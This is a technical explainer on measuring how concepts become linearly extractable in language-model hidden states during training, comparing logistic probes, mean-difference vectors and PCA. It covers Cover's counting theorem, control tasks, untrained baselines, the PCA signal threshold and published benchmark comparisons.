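# Tracking concept formation during training with linear probes, PCA and clustering

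## What linear extractability means and how it is tested

Tracking concept formation means measuring, at successive points in a neural network's training, how well a simple rule can read a concept from the network's internal activations. The concept may be grammatical, such as part of speech, or abstract, such as anger or moral wrongness. Most of this work concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The training loss averages the error over all these predictions, so a drop in the loss doesn't show which concept the network has learned, or when. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, give this as a reason for tracking individual concepts during training.

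### Hidden states, checkpoints and contrast pairs

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token position. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Wang and colleagues write a hidden state as $h_{\ell,t}(x,s)$, for layer $\ell$, checkpoint $t$, text $x$ and token position $s$, and any statement about a concept in a network has to specify all four. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions. In this model, a ten-token sentence yields 320 hidden states at each checkpoint.

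This work requires checkpoints saved during training, and few outside researchers could do it if developers didn't release them. Three open model series include these checkpoints: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and the LLM360 project's models. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 1 to step 143,000.

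To look for a concept, researchers need texts with it and texts without it. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the concept is present:

- She betrayed the woman.
- She greeted the woman.

The choice of token position matters even here. In a model that reads from left to right, the two hidden states at "She" are identical because the sentences have not yet diverged. At the verb they differ, but they would differ for any two verbs. At "woman" the word is the same again, so any difference must come from what the network has carried forward from the verb. The last position is therefore more interesting for a study of betrayal, although the network may have carried forward only the identity of the word "betrayed". Position also had an effect in Abdelwahab and colleagues' results, where probes on the final token scored close to 50% before the first layer,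 when the vector reflects only that token, and well above 50% at every later layer.

Even closely matched sentences can differ in more than the target concept. "Betrayed" is also rarer than "greeted", more negative, and suggests a longer acquaintance. Researchers cannot separate these properties from betrayal with one pair, so they use hundreds or thousands. For the concept of ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues took sentences from Project Gutenberg books as templates and had a language model write two versions of each. In one pair, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah posts, "I need the followers to see this". Both sentences quote someone talking about followers, but they differ in speaker and verbs as well as in ambition.

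### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen network to predict a label. For several classes it has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the only things that training adjusts. For a concept that is either present or absent, a single weight vector $w$ and a threshold are enough: the probe answers "present" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$. The points where the sum equals zero form a hyperplane, the counterpart in many dimensions of a straight line in the plane.

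Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name to monitor every layer of an image classifier without affecting it. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In a trained ResNet-50 image classifier, probes predicting the image's class had an error rate of 0.99 on the raw input and 0.31 after the last block of layers. They also probed Inception v3, another image classifier, at four points during two weeks of training, which is the design that concept-tracking studies follow.

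Probe error falls through the layers even though each layer computes its output from the layer below and so cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself does. Alain and Bengio concluded that probes measure the form of the information, not its amount. Deeper layers discard much of the information but leave the class in a form that a linear rule can use. The same holds across checkpoints. Before training starts, the text "She betrayed the woman" already contains everything needed to recognise a betrayal. A probe can detect that the network has begun to arrange its hidden states so that a linear rule can find the betrayal.

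### Four claims that a probe result may be taken to support

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained probes on image classifiers for the concept of a snake, among others. They took a probe's success in separating examples of a concept from unrelated images as evidence that "the model has learned the concept". That phrase can stand for at least four claims:

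- Some hyperplane splits the probe's own training examples without error.
- A linear rule fitted to some examples also classifies unseen ones.
- The concept is a leading source of variation among the hidden states, which is what principal component analysis (PCA) looks for.
- The network uses the concept in producing its output.

Konz and colleagues scored their probes on separate validation images, so their evidence applies to unseen examples. The evidence is weaker for their other concept, a transition from fine to coarse texture, because the validation set had 20 images, so each one accounted for five percentage points of accuracy.

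A linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly and still do no better than chance on new ones. For example, if three points in a plane don't all lie on one line, and we label each by tossing a coin, some straight line will always separate the positives from the negatives. But if we label a fourth point the same way, that line will predict its label only half the time.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, $(10a, c)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for past tense and $-1$ for present, and $c$ is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent. The two vary independently in a balanced set of examples. A rule that uses only the second coordinate classifies every new example correctly. Yet the coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, so the concept accounts for about 1% of the variation and tense for the rest.

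If we exchange the sizes, so that the hidden state is $(a, 10c)$, the concept accounts for 99% of the variance. If the later layers compute the output from the first coordinate alone, erasing the concept would still leave every output unchanged. Wang and colleagues make the general point that decodability does not imply reliance, and establishing reliance requires intervening on the hidden states.

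A network can also use a concept that no linear rule can extract. Let the hidden state be $(a, b)$, where each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and the concept is present exactly when the two signs agree. The positive examples sit at two opposite corners of a square and the negatives at the other two, so no line separates them. A later non-linear layer can still compute whether the signs agree. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

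In this reference, a concept is linearly extractable when a linear rule predicts it from hidden states not used to fit the rule, and does so better than suitable controls. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks represent concepts as linear subspaces of their hidden states, in the simplest case as single directions. If the hypothesis is true, we would expect probes to succeed, but their success does not establish it, because a linear rule may be detecting a property that merely accompanies the concept.

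### Why splitting the training examples shows so little

How easily can a hyperplane split examples that have nothing in common? Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the answer that now carries his name, while crediting several earlier authors with proofs of the same count. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and consider all $2^p$ ways of giving each point one of two labels. The points must be in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. A hyperplane through the origin can then separate exactly

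$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

of the labellings.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the existing points that a hyperplane can separate stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings have this property. Hence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

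When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum runs over every binomial coefficient of $p-1$ and equals $2^{p-1}$. Then $C(p,N) = 2^p$, which is the total number of labellings. Suppose a researcher has 128 contrast pairs, or 256 hidden states, in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B. If they are in general position, a hyperplane can separate them under any of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible labellings, whether the labels mark betrayal, mark sentences with an even number of letters, or are assigned by coin toss. The threshold $b$ in an ordinary probe makes this even easier. A probe could then reach perfect accuracy on its training examples for any concept at any checkpoint, including one from before the model's training began.

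The share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate drops abruptly when there are about twice as many points as dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it is exactly half at 8,192 points and below one in $10^{15}$ at 9,000. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight. The training sets of Abdelwahab and colleagues lie on both sides of this limit. They trained on 70% of 11,854 examples for the concept of ambition, about 8,300, and on 70% of 8,296 for investigation, about 5,800. If the points are in general position, then by Cover's formula a random labelling of the larger set has about a one in eight chance of being separable, and a random labelling of the smaller set is almost certain to be.

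General position is a strong assumption, however. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, observe that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and they prove that hyperplanes can then separate fewer labellings. If the 256 hidden states lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, and in general position within it, a hyperplane could split fewer than one labelling in $10^{20}$, so a perfect split would be a meaningful finding. In the extreme case, hidden states are identical, as they are for the two sentences of the betrayal pair at "She", and no hyperplane can separate them. But hidden states seldom lie exactly in a subspace, and a slight scatter in the remaining dimensions is enough to restore the full count of separable labellings, though with very thin margins between the classes. A researcher who has not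 measured the scatter should assume that a perfect split was possible whatever the labels.

### Held-out examples and control tasks

Cover called a new point ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that separate the training examples put it on one side and some put it on the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. The 256 labelled sentences therefore do not determine the label of the 257th, and the probe's answer depends on which of the many perfect hyperplanes the fitting procedure returns. Cover deliberately ignored any tendency of real patterns to cluster by category. Researchers want to detect that tendency, and the direct way is to measure accuracy on held-out examples.

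Held-out accuracy is only as good as the split. If "betrayed" occurs in the training sentences and again in the test sentences, a probe can score well by storing a label for each verb. It would do equally well if the labels were meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. They gave every distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Betrayed" might receive a 1 throughout, "greeted" also a 1, and "deceived" a 0. A second probe of the same design then learns the random labels from the same hidden states. The difference between the two held-out scores is the selectivity:

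$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The real task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, and the network was ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one non-linear hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the random tags shows that it could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising words. Even the linear probe had more capacity than it needed, since restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and raised selectivity to 33.0.

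A probe cannot learn the random label of a word that is missing from its training set, so its accuracy on the control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the others. If a researcher puts all sentences with "betrayed" and "greeted" in the training set and tests only on other verbs, control accuracy drops to chance by construction. Such a split is a more demanding test for a concept like betrayal, because the probe must generalize from one verb to another.

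The control task tests for only one shortcut, word identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters largely solves the task by returning the stored label for a known word and the most common label for an unknown one. If 4% of test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 85% of them, the table scores $1 - 0.04 \times 0.85$, or 96.6%. A probe that had learned negative tone instead of betrayal would pass the control with high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research that repeats the formula, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

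A further difficulty, more important for work across checkpoints, is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Subtracting it therefore corrects for more than the probe, and the size of the correction can change during training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially with a randomly initialised model, under all three probing methods compared. Suppose real accuracy stays at 90% from one checkpoint to the next while control accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Selectivity rises from 10 to 30 points, so a plot of selectivity alone would seem to show a concept forming, although the probe has become no better at reading it. Plotting real and control accuracy separately avoids the confusion.

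Abdelwahab and colleagues instead randomised each training example's label individually and tested the resulting probe against the true labels. Random labels carry no information about the real ones, so accuracy on a balanced test set should fall to about 50% however much the probe can memorise. This can expose a leak in the procedure, but it is a poor test of the probe's capacity. Their more informative control was to compress the hidden states with PCA before fitting, and they report good accuracy from probes with fewer than 80 parameters. By Cover's count, 80 weights can fit about 160 random labels, far fewer than the thousands of examples in these datasets.

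### The untrained network as a baseline

Even a well-controlled probe score on unseen examples may not be a result of training. A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different hidden states, and a probe can use the differences. Before Alain and Bengio trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, probes had a test error of 8% at the input and 2% after the network's random layers. The largest improvement came from the first non-linear operation. The random layers supplied non-linear features on which a linear rule happened to work better.

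A probe may also recover the label from a language model at step 0, before any training. A random network already gives "betrayed" its own vector and mixes some of it into the hidden states of later words, so the probe may be able to identify the verb and, from it, the label.

Hewitt and Liang included such a baseline by passing ELMo's trained word embeddings through context layers with random weights. The scores below are for linear probes, and control accuracy is calculated from the other two columns.

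| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Training ELMo in context improved the second layer's probe accuracy by only 0.3 points over random weights. Hewitt and Liang argue that this understates the change, because word identity is harder to recover from the second layer and a probe there must get its accuracy from something else. The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on the table's control column. Between ELMo's first and second layers, selectivity rises by 5.4 points while accuracy on real tags falls.

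The control score here is higher without training, whereas in *Probing via Prompting* it was lower. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept trained word embeddings, from which a probe can easily identify the word. "Untrained" can mean different things, so a study needs to specify which weights were random. It is also better to test several random initialisations than one, since each gives a somewhat different score.

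For a series of checkpoints, the natural baseline is the same network at step 0, tested with the same examples, layer and token position. If a probe for betrayal scores 85% at step 0 and 90% at the final checkpoint, training accounts for only five of the 40 percentage points by which the probe exceeds chance (50%).

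## Estimating a concept direction: probes, mean differences and PCA

A good probe score on held-out examples shows that examples with and without the concept can be distinguished by a linear rule. Researchers often also want a concept direction, a vector in hidden-state space along which the two groups differ. They can use it to score new texts, compare checkpoints, or add it to the hidden states and watch how the output changes. They usually estimate it from the weight vector of a logistic probe, the difference between the two groups' means, or the first principal component of the differences within contrast pairs. On the same hidden states, these methods can return vectors almost at right angles to each other. Across a series of checkpoints, they can also give quite different times for when a concept appears.

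The formulas below use $n$ contrast pairs. In pair $i$, $h_i^+$ is the hidden state of the text with the concept, $h_i^-$ is the hidden state of the text without it, and $\Delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ is their difference.

### The weight vector of a logistic probe

A logistic probe converts the sum $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over all $2n$ hidden states:

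$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n}\big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big], \qquad p_j = \sigma(w\cdot h_j + b).$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if text $j$ contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept direction is $w$ divided by its length. Every hidden state needs a label, but the texts don't have to come in pairs.

The loss depends only on how well the probe predicts the labels, so the probe puts weight on any coordinate that helps, including coordinates that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $(c+u,\ u)$, where $c$ is $+1$ with the concept and $-1$ without it, and $u$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. The concept changes only the first coordinate, so the mean difference is $(2, 0)$. A rule that uses the first coordinate alone classifies about 63% of examples correctly, because the noise often outweighs the concept. Given enough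 examples, a probe learns weights proportional to $(1, -1)$. These weights subtract the second coordinate from the first, which leaves only $c$ and makes every classification correct. The probe's vector is then 45 degrees away from the mean difference.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, there is nothing to cancel, and with enough data the two directions agree.

With little data, the weight vector also depends on when training stops. A hyperplane can almost always separate 256 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, and once it does, making $w$ longer lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the researcher must stop training at some point or add a penalty on the length of $w$. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that a probe trained from zero starts out along the mean difference. At $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ every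 $p_j$ is one half, so the first step of gradient descent is proportional to the sum of the positive hidden states minus the sum of the negative ones. Later steps can move $w$ far from this direction, especially with few examples. Two studies that report "the probe direction" may therefore be reporting somewhat different vectors.

### The mean difference

The mean difference needs no iterative fitting:

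$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

The mean difference requires a label for each text. The second form shows that pairing doesn't change the result, although well-matched pairs still help because they make the two groups of texts alike in other respects. The length of the vector is the distance between the two group averages.

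Im and Li prove that, of all fixed vectors $v$, the mean difference minimises the expected value of $\lVert h^+ - h^- - v\rVert^2$. This follows because an average minimises squared error. Adding the mean difference to each negative hidden state therefore brings it as close as possible, on average, to its positive partner. But the mean difference isn't necessarily the best classifier, and in the two-coordinate example it was far worse than the probe.

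The mean difference also contains everything else that differs on average between the two groups. If the sentences about betrayal are longer than the others, some of the vector represents length. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between this risk and that of PCA, which may miss the concept altogether if something else varies more.

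### The first principal component of pair differences

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used PCA as their main method for reading concepts such as truthfulness, morality and emotion. They named the procedure linear artificial tomography, or LAT. For a concept, it has four steps:

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept, beginning "Consider the amount of", and record the hidden state at the last token.
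2. Divide the texts into pairs, subtract one hidden state in each pair from the other, and scale every difference to length 1.
3. Centre the differences and compute their first principal component.
4. Use labels to decide which end of the component stands for the presence of the concept.

Leaving aside the scaling, the third step finds the unit vector along which the centred differences vary most:

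$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference. This formula contains no labels, and Zou and colleagues often paired texts at random. They report that between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. An advantage of working without labels is that annotators cannot bias the direction, but this is of little use with contrast pairs that researchers wrote to order, since the labels are then already known.

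Accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues removed the template from a task about how pleasant a scenario is. A network early in training may not yet respond to the question in the template, so a score that rises across checkpoints could reflect a growing ability to follow the question as well as the formation of the concept.

### How centring can remove the concept

PCA runs into trouble when every difference runs from the negative text to the positive one. Write each difference as $\Delta_i = \delta + e_i$, where $\delta$ is the shift that the concept produces in every pair and $e_i$ is whatever else distinguishes the two texts. The average difference is then $\delta + \bar e$. Centring subtracts it and leaves

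$$\Delta_i - \bar\Delta = e_i - \bar e.$$

Centring the paired differences before PCA subtracts their mean, which removes the concept, so PCA returns the largest source of variation among the incidental differences. For example, suppose the concept lies along the first coordinate and four pairs have differences $(3,2)$, $(3,-2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their mean is $(3,0)$, which points in the concept direction. After centring, the first coordinate is zero in all four, so the first principal component is $(0,1)$, at a right angle to the concept.

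Reversing some of the pairs restores it. If we reverse the subtraction in the last two pairs, their differences become $(-3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The four differences now average zero, so centring changes nothing. The variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 2.5 along the second, and the first component is $(1,0)$.

If a researcher reverses a share $q$ of the pairs, a fraction $4q(1-q)$ of the shared shift's squared length remains as variance after centring. This fraction is zero when no pairs are reversed, 36% when one in ten is reversed, and 100% when half are. Deciding whether to reverse each pair by coin toss is good enough, because with 256 pairs it preserves 99.6% on average.

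Zou and colleagues' procedure avoids the error by mixing the signs of the differences. When pairs are ordered randomly, the signs vary by chance. When the order is known, as in experiments that instruct a model to be honest or dishonest, they multiply every other difference by $-1$. The toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) offers two versions of PCA for contrast pairs. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both hidden states, so every pair contributes $+\Delta_i/2$ and $-\Delta_i/2$, and the signs balance. The other applies PCA to the raw differences, all taken in the same order. If the PCA routine centres its input, as standard routines do, the second version discards the shared shift. A researcher can also skip the centring and maximise the average of $(u\cdot\Delta_i)^2$, which does not depend on the sign of each difference.

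Centring the differences before PCA doesn't always remove the concept completely. If some pairs express the concept more strongly than others, that variation remains after centring, and PCA may still find the concept through it. Im and Li consider the opposite extreme, in which all the differences are identical. Nothing varies after centring, so the first principal component is undefined, even though a single vector describes the concept perfectly.

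### The sign of a principal component

If $v$ maximises the variance, so does $-v$. PCA software chooses between them arbitrarily, so the sign must be set later. *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the positive and negative texts and reverses the vector if the positive average is lower. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the sign by majority vote over labelled examples, separately at each layer.

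If the sign is not fixed, the same direction may come out as $v$ at one checkpoint and $-v$ at the next. The cosine similarity between them is then $-1$ and the scores of individual texts change sign, which can look like a large change even though the underlying direction is the same.

The labels used to choose the direction's sign should not come from the test set. Choosing the sign that gives the higher test accuracy turns every score below 50% into one above it. With 20 test examples, a direction unrelated to the concept would score about 59% on average. At early checkpoints, where real accuracies are low, a researcher could easily mistake this for early signs of the concept.

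### How strong a concept must be before PCA finds it

Even with balanced signs, the concept direction is harder to estimate with PCA than with the mean difference. The mean difference uses labels to give every difference the same orientation, so the noise averages out when the differences are added. PCA, which doesn't use labels, has to find the direction from variance alone.

To calculate the cost, suppose each difference has a random sign and consists of the concept's shift plus noise: $x_i = \pm\delta + e_i$. The noise is independent, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. Two ratios then decide what PCA can do:

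$$s = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad g = \frac{d}{n}.$$

The first is the squared length of the concept's shift relative to the noise in one coordinate, and the second is the number of dimensions per pair. The covariance of the differences is $\sigma^2(I + s\,uu^\top)$, where $u$ is the true concept direction. The differences therefore have variance $\sigma^2(1+s)$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2$ in every direction perpendicular to $u$. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls $s$ the signal-to-noise ratio.

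PCA on such data has a threshold, known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Let $d$ and $n$ grow while their ratio approaches $g$. The squared cosine between the first principal component $v$ and the true direction then tends to

$$\cos^2(v,u) \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \sqrt{g},\\[4pt] \dfrac{s^2-g}{s(s+g)} & \text{if } s > \sqrt{g}. \end{cases}$$

Paul's 2007 version of the result assumed Gaussian data and fewer dimensions than samples. Here the data aren't Gaussian, because the sign is positive or negative with equal probability, and hidden states often have many more dimensions than there are pairs. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) collects proofs that need neither assumption. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, among others, studied the same question in related models.

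For the mean difference the calculation is short. Averaging $n$ pairs reduces the noise variance in each coordinate to $\sigma^2/n$, so the noise in the average has a squared length of about $d\sigma^2/n = g\sigma^2$. In many dimensions it is almost at a right angle to $\delta$. Hence

$$\cos^2(\hat\delta,u) \approx \frac{s}{s+g}.$$

This has no threshold. Any concept with $s$ above zero pulls the mean difference some way towards the true direction.

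With 256 pairs in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, $g = 16$, and PCA does not detect the concept direction unless $s$ exceeds 4. The table gives the cosines and the accuracy each direction would achieve on new pairs, where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher. For Gaussian noise, accuracy equals $\Phi(\sqrt{s}\,\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and true directions.

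| $s$ | Cosine, PCA | Cosine, mean difference | Accuracy, PCA | Accuracy, mean difference | Accuracy, true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 50% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 50% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 74% | 86% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 92% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At $s = 4$, the concept is distinct enough that the true direction would order 98% of new pairs correctly, but the first principal component still does no better than guessing.

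PCA fails here because a small sample in many dimensions contains strong patterns by chance. With $g = 16$, pure noise produces some direction in which the sample variance is $(1+\sqrt{g})^2 = 25$ times the true noise variance. At $s = 2$, the variance along the concept is only three times the noise variance, so PCA returns the chance pattern. A direction that combines the concept with noise that happens to align with it has more sample variance than the concept alone, so the concept's own variance doesn't have to reach 25 times the noise variance. The variance along the best such combination first exceeds that level when $s$ passes 4.

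Now suppose that $s$ doubles from one checkpoint to the next, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The accuracy of the mean difference is then 60%, 68%, 81%, 95% and 99.8%, while the accuracy of PCA is 50%, 50%, 50%, 92% and 99.7%. A researcher who plotted only the PCA curve would report that the concept appeared suddenly between the third and fourth checkpoints, even though the network had been strengthening it steadily throughout.

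The date at which the concept appears to form would also depend on the amount of data. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) gives the same threshold as a limit on the ratio of dimensions to samples. In the present notation, PCA needs more than $d/s^2$ pairs, which is 1,024 pairs for $s = 2$ in 4,096 dimensions. With 1,024 pairs instead of 256, PCA would reach 89% at the third checkpoint, and a researcher would date the concept one checkpoint earlier in the same network.

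The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions and pairs. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that when both numbers are fixed, the probability of losing the direction rises with the noise. In practice, the PCA curve would be steep rather than vertical, and different samples of pairs would give somewhat different dates near the threshold.

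### When the noise is unequal

The formulas assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which describes real hidden states poorly. If most of the noise falls in a few hundred dimensions, $d$ in the formula should be closer to that smaller number, which lowers the threshold. With 256 pairs and noise in only 256 dimensions, PCA would begin to find a concept at $s = 1$.

Unequal noise can also hurt PCA, and more data doesn't help. Suppose the two texts in each pair often differ in length, though neither group is longer on average, and these differences produce 30 times the variance of an ordinary coordinate. A concept with $s = 16$ produces only 17 times that variance, so the first principal component will represent length. The mean difference is largely unaffected, because the length differences cancel in the average. If the concept continues to grow during training, the first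 component switches to it when $s$ passes 29. The concept again seems to appear suddenly, but for a reason unrelated to sample size. It may have been in the second component before then, but a researcher needs labels to identify it there.

A dominant first component isn't enough to identify the concept. Zou and colleagues plotted the variance explained by the first ten components for scenarios of high and low utility, and the first explained far more than the rest. They took this to suggest that models learn to separate the two kinds of scenario. A difference in length or writing style could produce the same plot, so their later classification and intervention tests are better evidence.

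### Comparisons on trained models

The published comparisons mostly favour the mean difference over PCA. They use finished models, where concepts are probably strongest, so they likely understate the gap at early checkpoints. Several also test a version of PCA that differs from Zou and colleagues' procedure, which limits what we can conclude about that procedure.

Zou and colleagues made their own comparison of the methods on utility, using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and pairs of scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. They measured how well each direction classified the scenarios, whether adding it changed the tone of the model's continuations, and how far accuracy fell when they removed it from the hidden states. Logistic regression classified best but had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. PCA and K-means, a clustering method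 that, like PCA, needs no labels, had substantial effects in all three tests, and the mean difference did best overall. We would expect this pattern if the probe had put weight on coordinates that only cancel noise, as in the two-coordinate example, because changing those coordinates need not change the model's representation of utility.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a much larger scale in *AxBench*. They generated data for 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models from Google), with 144 training texts per concept. Their test set included difficult negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. They found that methods based on hidden states, such as the mean difference, detected concepts best.

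Both PCA methods in this benchmark are at a disadvantage. One applies PCA to the positive texts alone after subtracting their average, which removes whatever those texts share. The other follows LAT but draws its pairs at random from all hidden states. In a balanced set, about half of these pairs come from the same class and don't differ in the concept, which halves the concept's variance. The noise is also larger than in contrast pairs, because the two texts in a pair share neither subject nor wording. A poor result for either method would therefore be weak evidence about how PCA performs on well-matched pairs.

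The mean difference vector may reflect differences between two models' writing as well as the concept, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the positive training texts and the Gemma model under study generated the negative ones. The difficult negatives offer a partial check on this, since GPT-4o-mini generated them too.

Im and Li compared the estimators by steering, which means adding each vector to a model's hidden states and measuring how its answers change. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The figures below are the average probability the model assigned to the desired answer. The last row is the unweighted average over all seven behaviours.

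| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of hidden states | Logistic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5% | 64.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 64.3% | 63.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 36.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| All seven | 71.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 56.2% |

The mean difference performed best on every behaviour. Im and Li attribute PCA's poor performance to the direction of greatest variance not matching the direction of the behaviour, and their plots for corrigibility show the positive and negative examples separating almost at a right angle to the PCA vector. But their formula takes all the differences from negative to positive, without the sign reversals that Zou and colleagues used, and centring such differences would itself produce an orthogonal vector.

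The vectors also differed in length, because Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length. If a vector of length 3 is short compared with the hidden states at that layer, no vector of that length could have changed the answers much. This would explain why the two PCA methods, which analyse different data, came within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour. The experiment shows that the mean difference is a good steering vector, but not how well PCA estimates a direction.

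The code-correctness study is closer to concept detection. Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to see whether a direction can distinguish working programs from faulty ones. They used each direction to pick the correct program from four candidates, so chance is 25%. They varied the source of the training pairs, and also the estimator, prompt and token position for constructing the direction. The estimator was the only one of these last three for which the same option did better on both benchmarks.

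The size of the mean difference's advantage over PCA varied. With all other settings the same, one configuration on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, gave 69% to 72% with the mean difference and 61% to 66% with PCA, depending on the model. On the 164 simpler problems of HumanEval, reading the last token with a plain prompt, the two methods were within a point of each other for two of the models (64.6% against 64.0% for Mistral, and 65.4% against 65.5% for OpenCoder). For a third, Qwen, the mean difference scored 74.5% and PCA scored 68.9%. The paper describes centring the pair differences on their mean for PCA. If those differences all ran from incorrect to correct, the centring would again account for some of PCA's deficit.

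The training pairs could matter far more than the estimator. When Ribeiro and colleagues included training data from other sources, the choice of data accounted for 75% of the variance in accuracy on BigCodeBench. They also built close to ideal contrast pairs, in which the faulty program was a copy of the correct one with a single small bug. On unseen pairs of this kind from BigCodeBench, the mean difference scored 83.3% and PCA 81.4%. When used to choose among the benchmark's ordinary candidates, the same directions scored 19.6% and 20.0%, below chance. Both estimators had found a real regularity in the training pairs, but it poorly predicted whether an independently written program works.

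*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on the test data when it compared a logistic probe with LAT. Both methods had to detect hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. On question-answering data from the HaluEval benchmark, the probe scored 92.8% and LAT 77.3%. When the directions learned from that data were applied to hallucinations in general, LAT did better, scoring 80.1% to the probe's 71.0%.

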